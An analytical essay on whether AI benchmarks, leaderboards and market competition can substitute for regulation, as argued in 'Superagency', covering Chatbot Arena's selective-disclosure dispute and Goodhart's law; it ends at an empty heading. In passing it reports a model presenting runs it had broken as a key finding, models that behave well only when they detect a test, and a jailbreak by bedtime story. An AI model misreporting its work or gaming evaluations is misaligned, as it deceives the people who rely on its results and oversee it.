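# Benchmarks, testing and market competition as de facto AI regulation in Superagency

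## The argument in Superagency

*Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* is a book by Reid Hoffman, the American investor who co-founded LinkedIn, and Greg Beato, a writer on technology and culture. Authors Equity published it on 28 January 2025. It argues that artificial intelligence will expand what people can do, alone and together, much as the printing press and the car did. Chapter five, "Testing, Testing 1, 2, ∞", deals with oversight. Companies that develop AI models already test them constantly, publish scores and compete for users. Hoffman and Beato treat this activity as a working form of control that moves faster than legislation. If they are right, this weakens the case for new AI laws.

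Hoffman has a stake in the AI industry, and he and Beato list his ties at length in the book's introduction, *What Could Possibly Go Right?*. He gave money to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, when it began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. He led the first investment round in its for-profit arm in 2019 and sat on its board from that year until early 2023. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi, and he backs other AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* that he leaves in December 2026.

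He also anticipates the objection that these ties disqualify him, and replies that he invests in AI because he expects it to do people good. That may well be true, but it only answers a charge of insincerity. The ties also give him a financial interest, because binding rules would impose costs on companies he has backed, and oversight through users' choices would probably impose fewer. That interest is a reason to check his premises closely, though it doesn't make any of them false.

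### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. One well-known benchmark, GPQA, is a collection of graduate-level science questions. By the time Epoch AI published *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026), GPQA had become saturated, meaning the best models' scores were too high to distinguish them. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark scores or users' votes. On Chatbot Arena, later run by the company LMArena, visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

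Evaluation is the broader term, covering any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It includes tests whose results a company never shares outside the company, such as when staff spend a week trying to get an unreleased model to explain how to build a bomb. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) object that developers and buyers often stop at static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short trials, which reveal little about performance in real use. They want continuing evaluation with a legal basis.

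Formal regulation means binding rules made by a public authority, with penalties for breaking them. Coglianese (2016) gives the usual definition, "a rule backed up by consequences", and cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new drugs once it finds them safe and effective. Industry self-governance means that companies set their own standards and check their own compliance, without legal compulsion. For example, a developer writes a safety policy, tests its own model against it and announces that the model passed. AI evaluations can be either, depending on who runs them and who can act on a failure. Abdu and Jacobs point out that the companies that build the models also play a key role in designing and marketing the tests. In their account, companies borrow the language of standards, which are older and better established, to make their own expertise look like a legitimate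 basis for policy.

### Early release without prior permission

One of the two ideas that chapter five draws on from outside the chapter is iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing a system early, watching what people do with it, correcting it and releasing it again. In chapter one, Hoffman and Beato praise the company because it "invited the public to participate in the development process" instead of keeping ChatGPT private until a small group of experts had declared it safe. They say the advantage of this approach is flexibility, since a developer who expects to be wrong about something can change pace or direction when the evidence comes in.

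Use by millions of people also reveals faults that benchmarks miss, because a fixed test finds only the faults its writers thought to look for. According to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Superagency*, a commercial digest with critical notes, the book's example is early versions of ChatGPT, which produced false information and mishandled certain prompts, problems that came to light through large-scale use. Once someone has noticed such a fault, researchers can include questions that test for it in the next benchmark.

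Permissionless innovation, which the policy researcher Adam Thierer set out in a 2014 book of that name, is a view about where the burden of proof should lie. Notes to a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) summarize his model as "innovate first, regulate later", with government regulating only as necessary and where existing law does not already apply. Thierer contrasts this with a precautionary mindset in which "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios" guides policy at every turn (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026).

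Releasing a product in stages and releasing it without a licence are separate ideas. A drug company also proceeds in stages, from small trials to large ones, but it needs official permission to continue. Superagency argues for staged release without that requirement. Early release gives the public something to test, and developers who don't need a licence can run the cycle at their own speed.

Hoffman and Beato divide the AI debate into four camps. Doomers fear that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. Gloomers worry about nearer harms such as job losses, disinformation and bias, and, according to the Kirkus review of *Superagency*, favour official oversight. Zoomers expect the gains to dwarf the risks and want to go as fast as possible. Hoffman and Beato are bloomers, who share much of that optimism but want developers to watch for risks along the way. Bloomers, they write,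 are "not unconditionally opposed to government regulation". They add that the "fastest and most effective way" to make tools safer and fairer is to put them in the hands of many different users.

### A reconstruction in five steps

The following reconstruction of the argument uses numbering and wording that are not in Superagency, and the text supports some steps more firmly than others.

1. Developers test their models heavily and publish the results.
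2. The tests track qualities that the public cares about.
3. Users and customers act on the results, so developers have to improve.
4. This loop runs faster than lawmaking.
5. The loop therefore does the work of regulation.

To see how the steps connect, suppose a company called Halden is about to release a chatbot. A university group maintains a truthfulness benchmark of 1,000 questions on subjects where many people believe something false. A model gets one point for each answer that avoids the error. Halden's engineers run the test and their model scores 58 per cent, while two rival models score 74 and 79. Halden publishes its score in the technical report released with the chatbot.

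So far the case follows the chapter almost word for word. *Superagency* says that developers today "test model performance in hundreds of different ways", in a passage that Bender and Hanna (2025) read aloud on their podcast in *The Anti-Bookclub Tackles 'Superagency'*. The developers then invent further tests to measure how good the tests are, and publish white papers on what they find. But a company can run tests without publishing the results, and Halden would have an obvious motive to leave the 58 out. The argument still holds if outsiders can run the benchmark themselves once the model is on the market, so it matters who created the test. According to SoBrief's *Superagency*, another commercial summary, the book describes benchmarks as tests that third parties create, and for that reason credits them with making developers accountable.

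The 58 per cent score is a useful warning if the test questions resemble what users ask, because a model that fails them will also tell a patient that antibiotics cure a cold. If they are trick questions that no user would seriously ask, Halden could have a poor score and a good product, or the reverse. Superagency partly acknowledges that technical measurements may not reflect public concerns. The same chapter quotes Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science and society, who revives the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's advice that his colleagues look at their work from the standpoint of a member of the public. Bender and Hanna reply that the book's public consists of users. The book's argument assumes that tests match public concerns, and someone has to check that assumption for each benchmark.

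Next, the score has to lose Halden customers. A hospital group's purchasing manager, choosing a model to draft patient leaflets, sees the three figures and signs with the rival that scored 79. Some subscribers read a news story about the result and cancel. Halden's managers see the lost contracts and move staff onto the problem. In Shortform's paraphrase, Superagency argues that companies with poor safety records lose credibility and market share, so more competition gives companies more reason to behave responsibly.

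This pressure continues even after a company would have met a legal standard. Suppose that a statute required 70 per cent on the truthfulness test. A company at 58 would have to improve, but a company at 79 would have no legal reason to do anything more. On a leaderboard, the company at 79 still has a reason to improve, because a rival could overtake it. According to SoBrief, Superagency argues that benchmarks shift attention from compliance to continuous improvement and turn development into a "communal Olympics". But a statutory minimum binds even the worst company in the market, whereas a ranking has no minimum. If one model scored 42 per cent and every other model on sale scored 40, the one at 42 would come first and win the customers.

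Eleven weeks later Halden releases a corrected version, which scores 77. A legislature that took up the matter on the day of the first release would probably still be hearing witnesses. *Superagency*'s argument is easiest to accept on speed, since a developer can change a model without asking anyone, while a statute needs a majority. Shortform reports the book's complaint that conventional rules are often either out of date by the time they take effect or so rigid that they stifle innovation. The comparison assumes that the developer starts work at once, but if Halden's customers don't mind the score of 58, the market puts no pressure on it to start.

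The final step is to compare the outcome with what regulation would have produced. Halden's chatbot is now more truthful, as a truthfulness rule would have intended, and nobody has fined or sued the company. In Coglianese's terms, the benchmark served as the rule, and the lost contracts served as the consequences. The substitution is imperfect because Halden had no duty to raise its score, and the model's improvement by week eleven gives no remedy to a patient who acted on the bad advice in week three.

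Superagency could answer that its critics hold testing to a standard that law does not meet either. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, it says that no regulation removes all risk, and that laws against robbery "aren't a guarantee that you won't ever get mugged". On this view, imperfect testing should be compared with imperfect statutes. The reviewer objects that street crime and language models are very different domains. A simpler problem is that the analogy favours law, since hardly anyone concludes from continued muggings that a legislature should repeal the offence of robbery and rely on reputation to deter it.

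The slogan "competition is regulation" circulates as a summary of the whole argument. On Bender and Hanna's podcast, it comes from a listener's parody, which places it between "innovation is safety", the title of the sixth chapter of *Superagency*, and Orwell's "ignorance is strength". The parody is no basis for attributing the words to Hoffman and Beato, and the slogan is cruder than the position they take elsewhere.

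### Supplement or substitute

"Does the work of regulation" can mean that testing and competition provide useful oversight alongside law (the supplement claim), or that they provide it well enough to make most formal AI rules unnecessary or premature (the substitute claim). A legislator who accepted the supplement claim could still vote for a truthfulness statute that covered Halden, while one who accepted the substitute claim would have a reason to vote against it.

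Hoffman's interviews mostly support the supplement claim. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), a public conversation two days after the book came out, he recalled the history of the car, one of the book's main precedents for iterative deployment. He said that the process "didn't mean no regulation" and gave the example of seatbelts, which the industry resisted. He thought insisting on them was right. He asked that rules respond to what is happening on the road, not to every accident someone can imagine.

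Hoffman's seatbelt example also shows the limits of market competition. Car makers competed for customers throughout those years, and anyone could see that people were dying in crashes. Yet by Hoffman's own account, makers resisted a cheap and well-understood safety device until someone compelled them to adopt it. In one of the book's favourite precedents, then, public knowledge and commercial pressure did not improve safety enough on their own, and a law was needed.

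In the same conversation, Hoffman called President Biden's executive order on AI "very well developed and handled". He approved of its requirements for security plans, monitoring at very large scale and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Asked what he would do if he were in charge of AI regulation, he said that companies should have safety plans and be able to say, if an official calls, what they have tested for and what they have learned. The new Trump administration was already trying to roll back some of Biden's orders, but Hoffman thought the vast majority of the companies would continue these practices regardless. If he is right, the order added little for those companies and mattered most for the rest.

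Hoffman tied testing to law more closely in an earlier interview than chapter five does. In Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him who should be liable when someone uses a language model to build a bomb. Hoffman answered that regulation should ultimately involve "a set of testing harnesses". A testing harness is software that gives a model a fixed set of requests and records how it responds. Hoffman proposed an extensive set of dangerous requests that a model ought to resist. If a user causes harm with a request in that set, the model's maker would be responsible. If the user found a route that the set does not cover, such as a story about a grandmother who recited explosives recipes at bedtime, the user would be responsible.

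Here the tests are much the same as in the book, but courts would enforce them. Hoffman's reason was that where developers are much better placed than individuals to provide safety, liability is part of what will make them provide it. He did not settle who would write the test set. This matters because a developer liable only for what the set covers would want it to be small. Cowen asked whether the standard would break down as knowledge of such tricks spread, and Hoffman conceded that it would be an arms race, as in cybersecurity.

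He also expected an early regulation to require that some person own and answer for every AI system, and he named the Commerce Department as the best place for oversight at the time. By November 2025 his attention had moved to relief from liability. In *How we regulate AI could decide the next century* (2025), an episode of his podcast Possible, he discussed new state laws on chatbot disclosure and AI therapy and the case for safe harbours, which are laws that protect a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. A safe harbour lightens the burden on developers, but it is itself a statute, and it helps only companies that would otherwise face liability.

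Some evidence also supports the substitute claim. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer thought Hoffman and Beato wanted to persuade readers that regulating the industry is undemocratic and inhibits progress. They write in the introduction that prohibitions, pauses and attempts to "micro-manage who gets to do what" will not help, although a few paragraphs later they say only that constraint "alone" is never enough. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Hoffman compared the European Union to a football referee, who never wins and whom few people like, and said that with its data protection law it had in effect told the AI industry to go elsewhere. One reader's notes on *Superagency* from November 2025 describe benchmarking as Hoffman's proposed first step, before anyone drafts new laws.

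That order of events is the best guide to the book's position. Superagency accepts law alongside testing and competition, which is the supplement claim. It also accepts a temporary form of the substitute claim, that most new rules are premature until public use has shown which harms are real. A permanent exemption from law would contradict the book's seatbelt example, its liability proposal and its sentence about bloomers. How long the temporary exemption should last depends on whether harms arrive singly and early, as car crashes did, so that people can learn from them while the damage is still bearable. Hoffman does not assume that every harm will arrive this way. When he listed his priorities as an imaginary regulator, he began with terrorists, rogue states and criminals who might take down the power grid, and he wanted protection against them in place beforehand.

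## Whether public tests measure what matters

Developers test heavily, and there is good evidence that a popular benchmark draws effort towards whatever it measures. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (Krier and Wang, 2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government commission benchmarks on national priorities. Krier and Wang argue that AI companies steer development by aiming for high scores on particular tests, so a small group that launches a successful test can influence what very large companies work on. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. No model scored above 2 per cent when it launched in 2024, but the best score was 25 per cent a few months later.

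Scores have since come close to the maximum. OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. The newsletter Latent Space gives the score as 97.6 per cent and calls the hardest version of the test completely saturated.

A rising score does not prove that the benchmark caused the rise. Models improved at many things over those two years, and better models would have solved some of the problems even if nobody had aimed at them. But the score did track a real ability. According to OpenAI, Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and nobody can prepare a model for those by showing it the answers. The argument in *Superagency* depends on public scores and useful ability rising together, as they did here. Mathematics is the easiest place to find this pattern because an answer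 is either right or wrong, which isn't true of much of what people want from a chatbot.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena gets round the missing answer key by asking users. Simply counting each model's wins would mislead, since a model that had mostly met weak opponents would look strong. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the chance that model A wins a vote against model B is

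P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The chance depends only on the difference between the ratings. If they are equal, the power of ten is 1 and the chance is one half. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A wins 1/1.56, or about 64 per cent, of votes. A 10-point lead means winning just over 51 per cent. The site calculates the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable.

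The method can also rank models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76 per cent of the time. That inference is sound only if the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs, users keep asking similar things, and a chain of matches connects every model to every other.

### Private testing and selective disclosure

Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that Chatbot Arena broke all three conditions. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they say the study began when one of those models seemed to be getting too few matches. They assembled about 2 million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

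Singh and colleagues' central finding is that developers could enter unreleased models under aliases, learn their ratings privately and withdraw them. They counted 27 such variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for vision models. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. The public leaderboard showed scores only for the models developers chose to release. The first step of the argument is therefore half right, because Meta did test a great deal but the public saw only a fraction of the results.

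Choosing the best of several scores inflates a rating even when no variant is better than another. Suppose that a company tests ten variants, all with a true rating of 1,300, and releases whichever scores highest. Each measured rating rests on a limited number of votes, so it differs from the true rating by a random amount. With roughly 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rating, so the published rating will be about 1,315. A rival whose single entry has a true rating of 1,308 will rank below it roughly three times in four, despite having the better model.

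A 15-point lead is worth only about two extra votes in a hundred, but scores on the leaderboard are close together. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice, and the identical copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulations are weaker evidence because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

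LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed those simulations. The size of the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, a figure Singh and colleagues chose themselves. LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. LMArena added that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. It also rejected the charge that its policy was secret, since it had published its testing rules in March 2024 and any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. By its count, Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

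LMArena is right about the simulations and right that the inflation fades. If the company in the example collects 2,000 new votes after release and pools them with the original 1,200, its 15 surplus points shrink to about 6. LMArena's point about margins of error is less convincing. The gap between two identical copies is noise, but a developer that may keep the higher score and discard the lower one can use that noise to gain rank. LMArena first answered the paper by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Willison (2025), who quoted LMArena's statements on his weblog as the disputes unfolded, objected that this answer did not address cherry-picking at all.

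LMArena also argued that any large gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. That is a reasonable defence as long as "best" can mean "preferred by voters". For the Llama 4 release, Meta entered an experimental version of its Maverick model, which LMArena later described as customized to optimize for human preference, but offered the public a different version to download. LMArena released the results of more than 2,000 matches, in which the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers than the public one, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta denied misconduct and said it had never hidden the experiment, while LMArena said Meta should have made the customization clearer. The votes accurately reflected which answers users preferred, but people who chose Llama 4 for its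 ranking got a different model from the one that was ranked.

### Unequal access to data

Developers can also train their models on the test's questions. When Arena sends a user's request to a company's servers, the company can keep it, and 7.3 per cent of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7 per cent combined.

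"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested the value of Arena data by training three copies of a small model, with none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the training examples drawn from Arena matches. Each copy then competed against the same opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, with another AI model as judge. The win rate rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 per cent as the share of Arena data increased. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so the training improved the model's answers to Arena questions but not its general knowledge. LMArena objected that ArenaHard involves no human voters and cannot show what would happen on the live site. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it is unsurprising that training on Arena data helps a model with Arena requests.

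The two sides disagree less about the shares of data than they seem to. LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent of the leaderboard's data, not the 8.8 per cent it attributed to the paper. But the 8.8 per cent covers only fully open-source models, and the paper's total is 38.6 per cent when open-weight models are included.

The site had also stopped showing many models without announcing it. Singh and colleagues counted 205 such models, while the official list of retired models had only 47. A retired model keeps the rating it had when it last competed, even though users have since begun to ask more about coding and mathematics and to write more in languages other than English. In a simulation where the tasks given to four models changed gradually, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four.

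LMArena changed several rules. It promised to mark retired models and, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* then stated openly that all developers may test multiple variants. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, namely a ban on withdrawing scores and a cap of, for example, three variants at a time. The company now calls itself Arena. Its policy, updated on 30 April 2026, requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can retest it. This deals with the Llama 4 problem, but it does not require developers to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

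### Goodhart's law

Halden, the imaginary company from the previous section, raised its chatbot's truthfulness score from 58 to 77 per cent. Its engineers could have done this by improving how the chatbot handles evidence, or by training it on the 1,000 published questions. Either method could produce the same score, so someone would have to test the chatbot on new questions of the same kind to find out which they used. If it scored 76 on those, the improvement was real, and if it scored 60, nearly all of the gain came from memorization.

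Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how they are being assessed start working towards the measure and lose sight of its purpose. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) apply the law to AI oversight in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, recalling that OpenAI admitted in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of several standard benchmarks were in the training data. This made it hard to tell how much of a gain came from ability and how much from familiarity with the questions.

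They think the problem is worse in AI than in schools or offices, because a model adapts to the test with no human in between. This is overstated for most benchmarks, since a model does not normally learn during a test, and its developer decides what to train it on next. Their stronger argument cites evidence that advanced models can recognize an evaluation. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass every benchmark of good behaviour. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

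The Volkswagen case also supports *Superagency*'s argument. The company gamed an emissions test that was required by law and backed by penalties. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to doubt any score that a company has had time and motive to work on, but it gives no reason to prefer statutory tests to voluntary ones.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Even a benchmark that nobody has gamed can be a poor guide to a particular job. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in autumn 2026 it compared that figure with how well models did its employees' work. In the first round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background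 as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff graded AI models' work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, so a score of 100 per cent would mean they could hand the task over. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Some failures were of a kind that benchmarks seldom catch. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test.

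A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the successors to both models. Epoch tested them and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that led the index, so leading the index did not show that a model could take over the work.

Results on a small set of tasks, all from one employer and graded by that employer, may not carry over to another office. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering. An overall score like this averages over different strengths. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 on the Epoch index against 164 for Fable 5.1. But Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*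 that Fable led by 167 to 164 on software alone. The second step of the argument holds better for a narrow test, read by someone who needs that skill, than for the overall rankings that get most of the attention.

### Whether safety tests attract the same effort

All of this concerns ability, but *Superagency*'s argument requires the same competitive pressure to improve safety, and there is little direct evidence about whether it does. Companies do advertise good behaviour. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent and best aligned model, "aligned" meaning that it acts as people intend. But the first scores in the announcement are for mathematics, for a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3, and for ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test on which Astra scored 100 per cent. Skill at attacking software appeals to security firms, but it is also one of the things safety testers worry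 about. Competition pushes that score upwards, and a ranking sets no level above which a score is too high.

Krier and Wang expect companies to neglect tests that don't promise easy returns. They give the example of measuring whether a model would escalate an international crisis, and add that a company that ran such a test might not share the results. They seem to be right about the incentives, because a company can win customers with a good mathematics score but would gain mainly embarrassment from publishing a bad safety score. Cost is not the obstacle, since IFP's proposal budgets $5 million for each new evaluation and training a leading model costs billions. Voters on Chatbot Arena are unlikely to make up for the missing tests, because a user who asks for something dangerous and is refused will probably vote for the other answer.

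Where developers do work towards a safety benchmark, Goodhart's law applies again. Jailbreaks, for example, are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Gasser and colleagues expect any fixed test of resistance to them to lose value as developers train for it and attackers invent new methods. Monitoring after release could reveal that a reassuring score was wrong, but Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found such monitoring underdeveloped compared with testing before release.

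### Exposure and replacement

Defenders of the argument can concede most of these faults and reply that the system finds and repairs them. *Superagency* describes this process when it says that developers invent tests of their tests. The Llama 4 episode supports the reply, since LMArena had published the match results by 8 April 2025, a few days after the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also supports it. Cohere had a commercial reason to show that the leaderboard favoured its rivals, so competition led to the criticism as well as the problem. Arena now explains scoring changes in its public *Leaderboard Changelog*, including a revised measure of how reliably models use a command line.

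New tests also replace old ones. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a score of 15.8 per cent for Fable 5. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on such tests to track practical usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that a model could take over a whole job.

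The repairs are slower and less complete than the reply suggests. Cohere's researchers first asked LMArena about the uneven sampling in November 2024. LMArena published a policy in December that promised consistent treatment, but the researchers kept seeing disparities, and their full account appeared the following April. By then developers had been announcing first places on the leaderboard for months. LMArena itself chose which remedies to adopt, and it kept private testing. No one checks most benchmarks this closely. When Epoch AI reviewed eight of them in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

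Outsiders must also be able to see a fault before they can expose it. Anyone could download Llama 4 and compare it with the version on the leaderboard, and Cohere could enter the same model twice and see that the scores differed. When a developer privately runs a safety test on an unreleased model, rivals can't download the model or repeat the test.

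## Whether users and developers can stand in for the public

An honest, well-designed benchmark can still test something that most people would not have chosen. Hoffman and Beato raise this point in chapter five when they quote Stilgoe, who published *We Need a Weizenbaum Test for AI* in *Science* in 2023. Stilgoe wanted to judge AI by its public value instead of by the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it take it for a human. IGC Publishing's *Testing AI, Students, 3* (2023) lists the six questions in his test. Who will benefit? Who will bear the costs? What will the technology mean for future generations? What will it mean for economies, for international security and for people's sense of what it is to be human? Is it reversible? What limits should there be on its use?

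The phrase "member of the public" appears to be Stilgoe's paraphrase. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, wrote of "a simple man" who would ask whether we need large data banks at all, while technologists ask how to make them safe. Weizenbaum thought the difference mattered because "whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers", which applies literally to benchmarks.

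No one could answer Stilgoe's six questions from a leaderboard, because the answers depend on who uses a model, on whom and for what. On reversibility, for example, iterative deployment assumes that a developer can correct or withdraw whatever goes wrong. But Weizenbaum observed that nobody liked the operating systems of certain large computers, yet too many people depended on them for anyone to get rid of them. Halden, the imaginary company, can replace its chatbot in eleven weeks, but a hospital group that has dismissed its leaflet writers can't reverse the dismissals that quickly.

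The weakness of Stilgoe's test is that its questions alone don't determine who answers them or what happens when people disagree. A developer could write its own flattering answers to all six and publish them. Hanna takes Stilgoe to be asking for public deliberation, which would need a procedure for hearing people and reaching a decision.

### What users can tell developers

Hoffman and Beato see mass use as close to that procedure. According to Shortform, they view development as a continuing conversation between developers and millions of users. They are partly right, since no developer's staff could predict everything that a night nurse or a farmer will ask. LMArena tells its voters that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Meta's testing of 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4 supports that claim, though it doesn't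 reflect well on anyone involved.

However, the voters are self-selected. *HUMAINE*, a Hugging Face post about a rival ranking by Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, argues that open voting probably over-represents people comfortable with technology. If 80 per cent of voters are programmers, 60 per cent of whom prefer model A to model B, and only 30 per cent of the other voters prefer A, then A wins with 54 per cent of the vote. But if programmers make up 5 per cent of the population, fewer than a third of the public would choose A. Prolific instead recruits a balanced sample and weights the answers to match the census. Prolific sells recruitment, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound.

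Even if the people who vote on chatbot replies were a perfect sample of the public, their votes would show only which of two replies they prefer. In a 2024 Pew survey that Shortform cites, 55 per cent of the public wanted more government regulation of AI, 62 per cent lacked confidence that government would regulate it effectively, and 59 per cent lacked confidence that companies would act responsibly. Someone can hold all three opinions and use ChatGPT every day, and neither their votes nor their subscription would reveal those opinions. The 55 per cent figure counts against the view, which Kirkus Reviews found in the book, that regulating the industry is undemocratic. The 62 per cent figure gives Hoffman and Beato some support.

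### Bender and Hanna's objections

Emily Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their March 2025 podcast episode contains more ridicule than argument, but its criticisms of chapter five are serious. Hoffman and Beato describe AI developers as "extreme data nerds" who love testing. Bender and Hanna reply that developers have terrible evaluation practices, and they cite their earlier research, including a 2021 paper with Deb Raji and others on benchmarks that claim to measure general ability. Epoch AI's finding that the models leading its index could not meet its standard for employees also supports their criticism. But "terrible" is too sweeping, because scores on FrontierMath rose along with real mathematical ability.

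Hoffman and Beato also credit developers for publishing white papers on their tests. Bender sees white papers as a way of "skirting peer review", in which independent specialists check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) report in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that comparisons between models have largely moved from peer-reviewed literature to press releases and company blogs, where developers highlight results on benchmarks they choose. These announcements now largely define the state of the art for researchers as well as the public.

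Peer review would help less than Bender implies. It can take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A reviewer also can't easily tell which unflattering results a company left out. Outsiders who rerun a test on a released model do some of the same work faster. Reviewers are experts too, so reviewing every paper would make the literature more reliable but wouldn't give the public more say.

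The strongest objection is that users are not the whole public. Hanna says that in the book people have to opt in to using a product before they have any say in it, and Bender adds that software also affects people when somebody else uses it. Neither accepts that releasing ChatGPT gave the public a part in developing it, and Bender calls iterative deployment "perpetual beta testing". Shortform notes that at launch OpenAI gave users little more than a brief warning that the system "may occasionally generate incorrect information", which does little to prepare them to take part in development. Beta testers can improve a product a great deal by reporting its faults, but the company still decides what to build and which faults to fix.

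### An applicant who never opted in

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that screens job applications. A thousand people apply for ten posts, and the software passes 100 applicants to a recruiter. It rejects a woman who took two years off work to care for her father, because it ranks people lower if they have a gap in their employment.

The applicant is not a user of the software, which the chain chose and the recruiter operates. Nobody has told her its name, so she couldn't look it up on a leaderboard. She can't switch to a competing product either, and if she applies to another employer, that employer may have bought the same software.

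Even a conscientious recruiter's feedback won't help her. The recruiter complains to the vendor when a hopeless candidate reaches an interview, but nobody interviews the good candidates the software rejects, so the vendor never hears about them. If 60 of the 900 it rejected would have done the job well, the chain still fills its ten posts from the other 100 and renews the contract. A thousand more employers would also report only the bad candidates who got through.

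Hoffman and Beato could fairly reply that the chain's interests overlap with the applicant's because employers want good staff. They do overlap when applicants are scarce, but when a hundred people apply for every post, the chain loses almost nothing by overlooking 60 good ones.

A better reply is that a benchmark, unlike a vote, can cover people who never use the product. A researcher could write 500 pairs of applications, identical except that one in each pair has the two-year gap, and count how often the software ranks each version higher. If the gap made no difference, each version would rank higher about equally often. The applicant wouldn't need to opt in. But somebody has to think of testing for gaps, the vendor has to give the researcher access, and the chain needs a reason to care about the result.

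Her position may soon be a common one. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that companies building AI agents expect them to decide whom to hire and fire, whether to pay an insurance claim and who receives public benefits. A public agency making such decisions has to meet legal and procedural requirements, and *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing tests are not good enough to check whether agents meet them. Weizenbaum feared that with large military systems no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says". A rejected applicant who asks the supermarket for a reason could likewise find that no one there is responsible for the decision.

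### Evaluations presented as standards

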